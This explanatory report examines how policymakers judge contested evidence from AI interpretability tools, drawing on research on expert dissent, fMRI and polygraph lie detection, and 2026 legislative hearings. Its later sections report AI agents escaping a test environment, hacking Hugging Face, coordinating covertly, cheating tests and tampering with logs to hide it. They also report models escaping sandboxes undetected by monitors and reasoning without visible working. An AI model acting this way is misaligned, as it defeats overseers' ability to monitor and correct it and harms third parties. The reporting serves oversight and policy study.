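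The numbers were chosen to mislead anyone who looked at only part of the table. Suppose 200 users of a cream improved and 80 got worse, while 100 non-users improved and 20 got worse. The cream seems to work because 200 is the largest number, but only 71% of users improved, compared with 83% of non-users. In the experiment, 65% of participants read the skin-cream table correctly, but only 45% read the minimum-wage table correctly, which is worse than guessing.

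Part of this gap came from political views. People with extreme views on income equality were 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than people in the middle when the data contradicted their views. That is much less than the 20-point gap, so something else probably contributed. For example, the minimum-wage text was more complicated, and readers had to think about districts instead of patients.

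Judging a deception detector requires the same kind of comparison, between how often it fires in deceptive conversations and how often it fires in honest ones. Many of these professionals failed to make such a comparison even when they had all four numbers, and a news report about a latent would usually include only one of them.

Wording mattered even more when there was no correct answer. Banuri and colleagues asked participants to choose between a safe and a risky treatment for a disease. The risky option was chosen by 22% of participants when the text described the outcomes as lives saved, and by 65% when it described the same outcomes as deaths. A developer could similarly report that a monitor found nothing in 99% of conversations or that it raised an alarm in 1%.

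In a small follow-up, 81 of the department's economists answered alone in the morning and in pairs in the afternoon. Accuracy on the table rose by 12%, though they had already seen the problem that morning. Discussion did not reduce the effect of wording.

### When scientists disagree in public

The public seems to tolerate uncertainty better than disagreement. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a review of research, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) report that people often react negatively to conflict between experts or findings, while margins of error mostly have neutral or positive effects on credibility. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 10,519 people in which adding a range to a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect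 trust in its source. Gretton and Mastroianni report that a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty around this estimate" may cause more distrust than a numerical range does, though the effects are fairly small.

The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a direct comparison between expert disagreement and agreed uncertainty. Some people were told that half of experts saw a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it. Others were told that all the experts agreed the question was uncertain. The sources lost more credibility in the first case, although the science was unsettled in both. This suggests that saying "specialists agree that this detector sometimes gives false alarms" would damage credibility less than saying "specialists are divided over this detector", even when both statements are true.

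It also matters who disagrees. van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, ran three experiments with 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 Australians. Each participant read 16 short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and someone else called the findings debatable. The dissenter worked either in the relevant field or in a different one, and sometimes had a vested interest, such as a job with a company that sold a competing product. Participants rated the original scientist and the claim from 0 to 10:

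| Sample | Trust in the scientist: outsider dissents | Trust: relevant expert dissents | Belief in the claim: outsider dissents | Belief: relevant expert dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6.54 | 5.83 | 6.19 | 5.54 |
| Online | 6.55 | 6.03 | 6.24 | 5.94 |
| Australians | 7.05 | 6.55 | 6.83 | 6.37 |

The effects are small to moderate, between 0.14 and 0.39 standard deviations. Every article included a dissenter, so the table shows only how much more a relevant expert's dissent hurts than an outsider's. The full effect of dissent could be larger. In the interpretability dispute, many of the best-known critics of SAEs are relevant experts, including people who built SAEs.

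Readers relied much less on vested interests. Only the students adjusted their ratings of the scientist and the claim when the dissenter had one. The Australians trusted such a dissenter less (3.96 compared with 4.95), but they did not rate the original scientist any higher. That could matter for AI, where many of the people arguing about interpretability work for companies that sell models or interpretability tools.

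Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, varied the level of scientific agreement in a survey and found that even modest dissent lowered support for environmental policy. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, more agreement instead reduced support among people who distrusted scientists, possibly because it looked like collusion.

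News reports can also make a dispute look more even than it is. Van Antwerpen and colleagues call it "false balance" when a journalist gives opposing claims equal weight regardless of the evidence or expertise behind them. A report that quotes one enthusiast and one sceptic on interpretability would look the same whether specialists were split 50–50 or 95–5.

### Belief, trust and taking sides

Dissent among experts might lead an official to doubt the particular claim, to trust the researchers less in general, or to use the disagreement as an excuse to side with whichever experts have the more convenient view.

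The first effect has the best support. Belief in the claim fell in all three of van Antwerpen and colleagues' samples, and experiments that instead told people experts agree are consistent with this. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* summarises earlier research in which telling people that climate scientists agree improved their understanding and increased support for action. The pattern may extend to AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement raised support for AI research indirectly, by changing how much agreement people perceived.

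The evidence that dissent lowers trust is nearly as strong, but has more exceptions. Chinn had 1,995 people read about a real discovery, followed by a fictional comment from another scientist. The Badger Herald reports that disagreement lowered trust in scientists and in the scientific method. Gretton and Mastroianni also cite an experiment on whether red meat causes cancer, in which conflicting messages reduced trust in scientists. The loss was greater when researchers or findings disagreed than when a single source changed its advice. However, one experiment in the 2019 review found more trust when outside researchers pointed out the uncertainty in news stories than when the project's own scientists did.

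People also explain expert disagreement in different ways, according to surveys that van Antwerpen and colleagues summarise. Those with less education were more likely to blame incompetence, while those with more education tended to blame bias or the complexity and randomness of the subject. People who thought they knew the field well were more likely to blame bias alone. An official who feels well informed might therefore mistake a dispute about methods for a conflict between people protecting their own interests.

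Evidence on taking sides is mixed. Of the three effects, only taking sides has direct support from a study of policy professionals, Banuri and colleagues' minimum-wage test, but that test had no disagreeing experts. The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change* describes a similar pattern in the public. People who strongly believed in man-made climate change updated their beliefs more after unexpectedly bad news than after unexpectedly good news, while people with weaker beliefs did the opposite. But Hjort and colleagues found little confirmation bias among Brazilian officials. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), reports four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website. Prior beliefs affected how much people trusted a fact but not how they reacted to its uncertainty.

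People may be less inclined to take political sides on AI, at least for now. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) reports that political ideology predicts Americans' views of AI science much less well than their views of climate science. It also found that people saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they thought AI science was having unintended consequences. So an official may have no partisan view of interpretability but still distrust its researchers.

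### What experiments about AI have tested

Recent experiments on AI have mostly varied the message, not the amount of expert disagreement behind it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, described AI's environmental effects to 2,142 Americans as either good or bad. The good version lowered support for regulation. No participant saw both sides argue. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses a survey of 111 AI experts to study why experts disagree, not how outsiders react to the disagreement.

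*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares people's answers before and after a Harvard event about the risk that AI poses to human survival. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The few self-described experts who changed their minds all lowered their estimates. People also became more confident on average, including those whose estimates stayed the same.

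These figures measure the effect of the whole event, so they don't show how people react when experts disagree. The audience was also unusually worried about AI. Among respondents who answered both surveys, 96% agreed afterwards that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll. There were probably very few newcomers, since the reported likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 is what nine people all moving in the same direction would produce (2⁹ = 512).

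### A disputed fact and a disputed tool

These results apply only partly to interpretability, because most of them concern disagreement about a fact, while the dispute over SAEs is about a measuring tool. If half of experts deny that aluminium causes Alzheimer's disease, a reader has a direct reason to doubt that it does. Disagreement among doctors about whether a thermometer works makes a high reading weaker evidence of a fever, but it doesn't make a fever less likely than it was before the reading.

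So doubts about an SAE should move an official back towards the view they held before the alarming finding, but no further. The experiments give some reason to fear that people would go further. In van Antwerpen and colleagues' study, when dissenters called a finding "debatable", readers trusted both the claim and the scientist less. An official who reacted the same way might hear that SAEs are unreliable and conclude that the model is safe.

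The experiments' settings also differ from AI policymaking. An article of about 50 words on the flight of birds has little in common with a briefing on a commercial AI model, where delaying a release could cost a company a lot of money. Except for the study of tax letters, the experiments on officials measured beliefs within minutes of showing them the evidence. Officials also rarely judge such evidence alone. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like those in their sample.

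### An experiment on the interpretability dispute

A direct test could recruit legislative staff and agency officials, since they write many of the briefings. As in Vivalt and Coville's survey, participants would first give the probability that a certain AI model deceives its users. They would then read that a detector inside the model had fired during a safety test. For half of them the detector would be an SAE latent, and for the other half a linear probe. Each would get one of four accounts of the dispute:

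| Version | What the briefing adds | What a careful reader would do |
|---|---|---|
| No dispute | Nothing | Judge the detector by its test results |
| Accurate | Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back basic research on SAEs after they did worse than linear probes | Be warier of the latent, but not of the probe |
| Garbled | Google DeepMind cut back its work on mechanistic interpretability | Check the claim before discounting either |
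| Agreed limits | Specialists agree that such detectors sometimes fire in honest conversations | Ask how often |

All participants would also see how the detector had performed on new conversations. It would have fired in 80 of 100 deceptive conversations and, depending on the group, in either 20 or 80 of 100 honest ones. With 20, the likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who started at 10% should rise to about 31%. With 80, the ratio is 1, and nobody should change their estimate. Because these figures already measure how well the detector works, news of a general dispute should make little further difference, and a large change would be an overreaction. Participants who end up below their starting point have confused doubt about the tool with evidence that the model is honest.

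The design could also separate the three effects of dissent. Participants could afterwards judge an unrelated finding by the same researchers, which would measure trust. Some participants would get a reassuring result instead, in which the detector flagged nothing, to test for side-taking. If supporters of strict AI regulation used the dispute to dismiss the reassuring result but not the alarming one, and opponents did the reverse, both groups would be choosing the experts who suited them. Participants should also choose a next step, such as ordering more tests or delaying the model's release, because Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that people can misjudge uncertainty and still spend money sensibly.

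An experiment would need about 175 people for each of the four accounts, or 700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, which is typical of van Antwerpen and colleagues' results on trust. Hjort and colleagues recruited 764 officials, so a sample of this size is feasible. Detecting side-taking would require many more participants, unless each one judged several briefings about different models.

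A fifth version could test whether an opening explanation helps officials discount the latent without discounting the probe. The briefing would begin by saying that researchers routinely test new tools against older ones and drop those that do worse. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a similar experiment, in which changes in COVID-19 guidance damaged experts' credibility less if people had first read that such changes are normal and a sign of scientific progress. If the explanation worked, developers and advisers could start using it with almost no effort.

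## How courts and governments handled contested lie detection

Courts and security agencies had to deal with disputed lie detection methods long before the dispute over AI models. Some experts said that measurements of the body showed whether someone was lying, and other experts doubted the methods. Courts mostly excluded the evidence, while government agencies kept using it.

### A brain scan in a fraud trial

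Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in American nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of fraud for billing public health insurance at higher rates than the work justified, and he said he had tried in good faith to follow confusing rules. To support this claim, his lawyer contacted Steven Laken, whose company sold lie detection by functional MRI (fMRI), a type of brain scan. The federal appeals court that covers Tennessee describes what followed in its opinion, *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (Stranch, 2012).

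Laken scanned Semrau twice on one day in December 2009. The scan about billing codes indicated that he was honest, but the scan about separate charges for a medical test indicated deception. Laken blamed fatigue, repeated that scan two weeks later with shorter questions, and got "not deceptive". The trial judge did not let Laken testify. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on the others it considered, and he appealed.

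Federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court gave them four factors to consider: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its error rate is and what standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

Laken's method did reasonably well on testing and peer review. Researchers had tested it in laboratories and published the results, though the prosecution pointed out that Laken had done most of the supporting research himself. The method failed on error rates and general acceptance, largely because nobody knew how well it worked outside the laboratory.

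In the laboratory studies, volunteers did a task such as "stealing" a ring or a watch and then answered questions about it in the scanner. They usually received a small payment if their lie went undetected. Laken reported accuracy of 86% to 97%, but admitted that a study with a mock act of sabotage had reached only 71%. Nobody had studied people who faced prison and were answering questions about things they had done years before. Semrau, at 63, was also older than any of the volunteers, who were all between 18 and 50. A statistician, Peter Imrey, testified that there were "no quantifiable error rates that are usable in this context".

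More studies might not have solved the problem. Researchers can measure an error rate only if they know who is lying, and in a real case the suspect may be the only person who knows. Stranch therefore questioned whether anyone could test the method on real lies.

The third scan raised a separate concern about repeat testing. Laken dismissed the failed scan, saying that the method had "a huge false positive problem" and that in one study it had cleared only 6% of truthful people. Stranch objected that this excuse would justify rescanning anybody until they passed. If a scan clears one liar in ten and the results are independent, a liar who gets five scans has about a 41% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). Someone who searches a large dictionary of latents for one that gives the desired answer also gets many chances to find it by luck.

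Laken's report also seemed to treat the 6% as the chance that a person who fails is really lying, which Imrey testified was wrong. If the test fails 94% of truthful people and every liar, a suspect who had a 50% chance of lying beforehand has about a 52% chance after failing, since 1 ÷ (1 + 0.94) ≈ 0.52. The failed scan is nearly worthless as evidence, but it does not suggest that the suspect is honest. *More on Semrau (2012)*, a legal commentary, said the court's opinion could have been clearer about which error rate applied to what.

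Stranch also upheld the exclusion under a separate rule, which lets judges keep out relevant evidence that is too likely to mislead a jury. The prosecution had not known about the scans, so Semrau could have kept a bad result to himself and risked nothing by taking them. The scans also assessed his answers only as a group, and Laken conceded that Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions and still passed.

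The Sixth Circuit asked only whether the trial judge had made a reasonable decision on the evidence available, and it could not consider newer research. It did not rule that fMRI lie detection can never work. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the outcome right, at least given what people knew at the time.

### Spies, loyal employees and the polygraph

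The polygraph, a much older method, records signs such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then judges whether the person is lying. Fear or anger can produce the same signs as lying. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military courts, writing that there was "simply no consensus" that it was reliable (quoted in Defense News' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, 2026).

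The most thorough review is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which the US Department of Energy commissioned while it was using polygraphs to screen staff with access to nuclear secrets. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. It concluded that for people with no training in beating the test, the polygraph could tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It expected screening to be less accurate, because examiners have no particular event to ask about.

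Even an accurate test would be unreliable for identifying spies when they are rare. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than it expected from real screening. The index uses the same scale as AUROC, on which 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| How the test is set | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
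|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| To limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 5% |

At the more sensitive setting, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail, a likelihood ratio of 5. A failed test is useful evidence, but it raises the chance that someone is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.5%. If police gave the same test to suspects, half of whom were guilty, 83% of those who failed would be guilty. The National Research Council therefore warned that a polygraph good enough for criminal investigations might be unsuitable for screening.

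The committee also worried about the widespread belief it found among security officials that passing "cleared" a person. When the test is set to limit false alarms, almost everyone passes, including most of the spies. Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI for 15 years, and the committee thought he would probably have passed the kind of test the FBI was using.

Courts were stricter with some methods than with others. The committee pointed out that courts had long admitted bite mark, fingerprint and handwriting evidence, even though there was less research on the accuracy of bite marks and fingerprints than on that of the polygraph. A method that draws heavy public criticism can therefore get a worse reception than one that few scientists have examined.

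### Why the agencies kept it

In April 2003 the Department of Energy proposed to keep its screening programme. According to the Associated Press (2003), Stephen Fienberg, who had led the review, replied that relying on the tests was probably a greater danger to national security than dropping them.

The Department of Energy gave a fuller answer two years later. Its *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2005) accepted many of the committee's doubts but argued that the polygraph was still useful, noting that employees at other agencies had admitted during examinations to giving secrets to foreign intelligence services or planning espionage. The department also compared a failed test to an anonymous tip. Investigators check such tips, which may be mistaken or malicious, and do not punish anyone based on a tip alone.

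The admissions do not show that the polygraph detects lies. People may confess because they believe it does, and the committee agreed that this belief could make the test useful for getting admissions and deterring spies. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* describes an earlier study for Congress in which National Security Agency staff who decided on clearances cared more about what people admitted than about their test results.

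The comparison with an anonymous tip is a better argument, and the committee had recommended that agencies which insisted on screening treat a failed test only as a trigger for investigation. But this works only if the investigation can reach a conclusion. The CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which in practice suspended some officers for years. Brian O'Neill, a former CIA officer, writes in Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that agencies have halted security clearances after strong reactions to a question, even when nobody documented disqualifying behaviour. These people lost the job or the clearance, although officially they had not been punished for failing a test.

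In 2006 the review finally led the department to stop routine screening without a specific cause, apart from some random tests. The department then expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people, compared with the more than 20,000 who could have faced tests under the earlier plan.

Agencies also had to decide who gets access to secrets, often with little evidence, while courts already had juries to decide whom to believe. The demand has continued. In August 2026 investigators gave polygraphs to about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff in a search for leaks. The Pentagon has also budgeted $31 million for a newer polygraph with AI scoring. In July an official told Defense News that the AI models were trained mainly on data from laboratory studies of volunteers, the same weakness that counted against Laken. After critics raised concerns, the agency responsible said that its current research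 did not include chatbots or the analysis of faces and voices. It did not say what had happened to its other models for detecting deceptive speech.

### How cigarette makers used doubt

Disputes over lie detection have mostly been between people who wanted a working test and people who doubted that they had one. The history of tobacco shows what can happen when a powerful industry benefits from doubt. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer had been published by 1950. *Conspiring to Fight Science* describes how the heads of almost all the major American cigarette makers met in New York in December 1953 and decided to fight the evidence through public relations.

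The tobacco companies' adviser, John Hill, persuaded them to fund science instead of avoiding it. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the strategy included amplifying scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease. In a 1969 document, the cigarette company Brown & Williamson stated the aim: "Doubt is our product". *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* concludes that the industry's disinformation significantly delayed efforts to deal with the harm from tobacco.

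The tobacco companies paid for much of the doubt they spread, whereas in the dispute over SAEs, researchers published disappointing results about their own tools. But a company can use honest dissent without having paid for it. A developer whose model had set off a deception probe could accurately quote DeepMind's researchers on the weaknesses of SAEs and leave out how well the same researchers' probe had worked. Campaigners for regulation could publicise an alarming latent without mentioning that it had never passed a control test. According to the European Environment Agency, public health groups tend to emphasise harm and industry groups tend to minimise it.

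When someone cites doubts about a tool, officials can check whether they have relied on it before. A developer that cited a deception latent's inactivity as reassurance should not be able to dismiss the latent as meaningless once it activates. One result can deserve more trust than the other, since a detector may rarely miss deception but often give false alarms. In that case, the developer should publish both error rates before it knows what the detector will find.

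### Who has to prove what

Scientific doubt kept Semrau's scans out of court, but it did not stop agencies from using polygraphs, and it helped cigarette makers avoid regulation. Much of the difference came from who had to prove their case. In federal court, the side offering an expert must show that the expert's method is reliable, so doubt hurt Semrau. Security agencies can refuse access on much weaker evidence than a court needs to convict. Cigarettes were already on sale, so doubt helped the companies while governments waited for proof of harm.

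Legislators can make the same choice for AI. If a regulator must prove a model is dangerous before stopping its release, doubts about an alarming internal finding help the developer. But if the developer must show that the model is safe, doubts about interpretability weaken any reassuring findings the developer offers.

The consequences of a mistake matter too. A false alarm on a polygraph can end a loyal scientist's career, and a missed spy can give away nuclear secrets, which is why the Department of Energy tried to reserve the test for the most sensitive cases. A false alarm about an AI model might lead to a few days of extra tests, or cost a great deal of money if it takes a widely used product off the market. Evidence too weak to justify a ban may therefore still justify extra tests.

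### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Researchers can record every activation in a model and repeat an experiment exactly. An fMRI scanner tracks only changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Nobody could repeat Semrau's test exactly, because he was very tired after two scans and had already seen similar questions by the third.

Doctors can use an imperfect screening test for cancer because a biopsy can confirm the result, but the National Research Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. When a detector flags an AI model's conversation, investigators can follow up by reading the transcript and running repeatable steering experiments, but they may still have many false alarms to check. If one conversation in a million contains a cover-up and the detector wrongly flags one honest conversation in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms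 for every real case.

It is also easier, within limits, to find out when a model is lying than when a person is. Researchers know the right answer when they plant a hidden objective, as Marks and colleagues did, but this resembles a lie-detection experiment that asks volunteers to steal a ring. The main objection in Semrau's case, that the error rate outside the laboratory was unknown, still applies to deception that nobody planted. A complete record of the model's activations does not remove this objection, because it does not show which activations indicate a lie.

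Outsiders can repeat an experiment only if the developer gives them enough access. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory gave the National Research Council's committee a working copy of its computer program for scoring polygraphs, but not enough detail for anyone to verify the laboratory's claims. At times it told the committee that the material was proprietary. A regulator who receives only a developer's summary of its findings about a model's internals would have even less to check.

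## What legislators and official bodies did with AI warnings

Legislators have rarely had to decide how much weight to give a finding about a model's internals, because hardly anyone has shown them one. The warnings American lawmakers took up in 2026 were mostly about what AI agents had done to other people's computers and what researchers said when they quit. Official research bodies have paid more attention to internal evidence, and their view of it is close to that of specialists.

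### Official assessments of internal evidence

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, published one of the more detailed assessments, *Loss of Oversight*. AISI staff interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities about how people might lose the ability to audit and monitor AI. A summary by the lead author, Jordan Taylor, describes "white-box" methods, which examine a model's internal representations, as a "promising backstop" that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Companies have started to use linear probes in some products, but the more advanced techniques are still experimental.

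An official who had read this would be harder to mislead with the garbled newsletter account of DeepMind's decision.

Taylor's personal view, which bears on Anthropic's auditing game, is that auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have given a model if the model is aware of it. They can do this with white-box methods or with prefill attacks, in which someone writes the start of the model's answer and lets it continue. Taylor thinks traits that the model is not aware of, such as an isolated hidden trigger, are usually much harder to catch.

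The AISI report also found that the reasoning a model writes out before it answers is among the most compelling kinds of evidence for convincing decision-makers to act. Anyone can read a sentence in which a model proposes to hide something, but a specialist has to explain what a latent represents, and another specialist may disagree.

That written evidence is becoming less informative. AISI followed up in December 2026 with tests of recent models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the limit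 for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

In another test, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

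If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, officials will have to depend more on internal evidence, and AISI does not claim that such evidence is ready. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that are "poorly understood". AISI's research agenda lists as an open question whether several detectors together can catch lies better than a single probe. In a summary, Taylor recommends finding out which monitoring methods are likely to fail together. Nanda's case for using a mediocre internal test depends on that test not failing in the same cases as the other methods. Taylor also advises developers to keep some sources of evidence out of training so that they remain an independent check.

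The United States government has treated interpretability mainly as research to fund. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House described the inner workings of frontier models as poorly understood and recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness. This suggests that it did not think existing tools already worked well.

### From a film clip to real incidents

At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi used a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate the danger of AI escaping human control, according to the transcript (US Congress, 2025). Lawmakers had a real case by July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

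Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) described two legislative proposals on 23 July, soon after the disclosure. One would let federal authorities halt AI models, and the other would make developers of the most powerful models submit them to accredited security auditors. The sponsors had probably started before the disclosure, because bills like these take time to write, but the incident gave them a reason to hurry. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu cited the hacks as the reason to pass the kill-switch bill before the end of the year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

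*Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on 4 September that no committee seemed to be preparing a hearing. Twenty representatives had signed a letter asking for open hearings, but a congressional staffer said such requests had vanished "into the August recess void". The Senate was away until 14 September, and members were busy with a budget bill, the Iran war and their re-election campaigns.

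The next week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, a Reuters story, reported that the warnings drew a broader reaction than earlier ones, including from lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI. Democrats led the calls for new rules, but Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz and Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Anna Paulina Luna also spoke up.

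Other lawmakers wanted details of the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, Hawley called the company reckless for continuing its tests after it had detected problems. By OpenAI's own account, an internal team had seen an agent use an unauthorised message board and reach the internet without permission in late May, but the company did not understand the implications at the time and kept testing despite this plain behavioural evidence.

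Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked OpenAI about reports that its agents had used public websites to coordinate. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for senators from both parties on 16 September. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety campaigner; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack for METR.

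Researchers who had struggled to get meetings with legislators suddenly got many. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a magazine report in which Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, describes a meeting planned with one representative where about six came through the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" The same post quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI had gained as much importance among voters in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues.

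### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on "rogue AI" less than four weeks after Irwin reported that no hearing was in sight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation. The table summarises what the five witnesses reportedly told the senators.

| Witness | Main evidence | Request to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter, METR | The investigation of the Hugging Face attack | More public disclosure of capabilities, safeguards and incidents |
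| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Models that deceive people and recognise tests | Evaluators inside companies, stronger monitoring, readable reasoning |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | The same attack, and warnings from an OpenAI researcher | Disclosure, and less computing power for automating AI research |
| Paul Ohm, Georgetown University | Gaps in the law that the attack exposed | Strict liability for serious harm |
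| Kurt Gaudette, Dragos | An AI-directed attack on a Mexican water utility | Better sharing of information about cyberattacks |

According to Painter's figures, reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, and roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. They had also found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. The incident made effective testimony because a senator could understand all of this without knowing what a latent is. Investigators also had messages and files to examine, so the case that the agents had hidden their cheating did not depend on the label of a direction in activation space.

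Kokotajlo came closest to making the usual argument for looking inside models. In his spoken statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he gave three reasons why people will get worse at noticing misaligned AI: models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their thinking, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide what they have done. He added that the agents in the attack had apparently been through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests.

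Amodei drew on similar worries to argue for an MRI for AI. Kokotajlo asked the government to make companies more transparent and did not mention interpretability. He pointed out that METR got only six days on OpenAI's premises and could investigate only one of several incidents. He also wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from around half to about 10%.

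LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hobbhahn wanted qualified outsiders to have the same access as employees throughout a model's development, and wanted models to keep reasoning in a form humans can follow. Employee-level access might well include activations, so his proposal could bring evidence from inside the model into audits without Congress having to discuss it. In his own account, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn thanked the senators for taking the issue seriously and compared a scheming model to an insider threat, a familiar idea to a committee on homeland security.

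One exchange touched on the problem behind the interpretability dispute. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could not clearly understand. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. He said nobody had a reliable technical solution, and he called training other models to translate "a very brittle solution". The same worry about brittleness applies to Anthropic's activation verbalizer.

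The senators mostly took up other matters. Hawley kept returning to liability, which he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it". Andy Kim worried that companies were leaving many incidents unreported. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that slowing down would help China, but Gallego doubted that a government that censors the internet, as China's does, would let rogue agents run loose. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Blumenthal dismissed the companies' "morally binding" pledges to the White House as unenforceable. Several lawmakers backed Painter's request for more public reporting. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, though Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced plans for a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents hack other systems.

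Ohm told the senators that autonomous agents fit badly with criminal laws that depend on proving what a person intended. He recommended strict liability, under which the victim has to show only that the product caused the harm. In such a case, nobody would need to establish, through interpretability or otherwise, whether the agent knew it was breaking the rules. Evidence from a model's internals would matter more if Congress wrote rules about what developers must check before they release a model.

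### Whether incidents and insiders counted for more

The sequence of events fits the idea that incidents and named insiders influenced legislators more than evidence from inside the models did. Anthropic had published its findings about latents for concealment and manipulation in Mythos Preview in April 2026, but none of the bills, letters and speeches described above is known to have relied on them. Nearly all relied on the Hugging Face attack or on Coxon's warning. Witnesses at a New York City Council hearing in October again included people who had left major companies. dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) names Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind.

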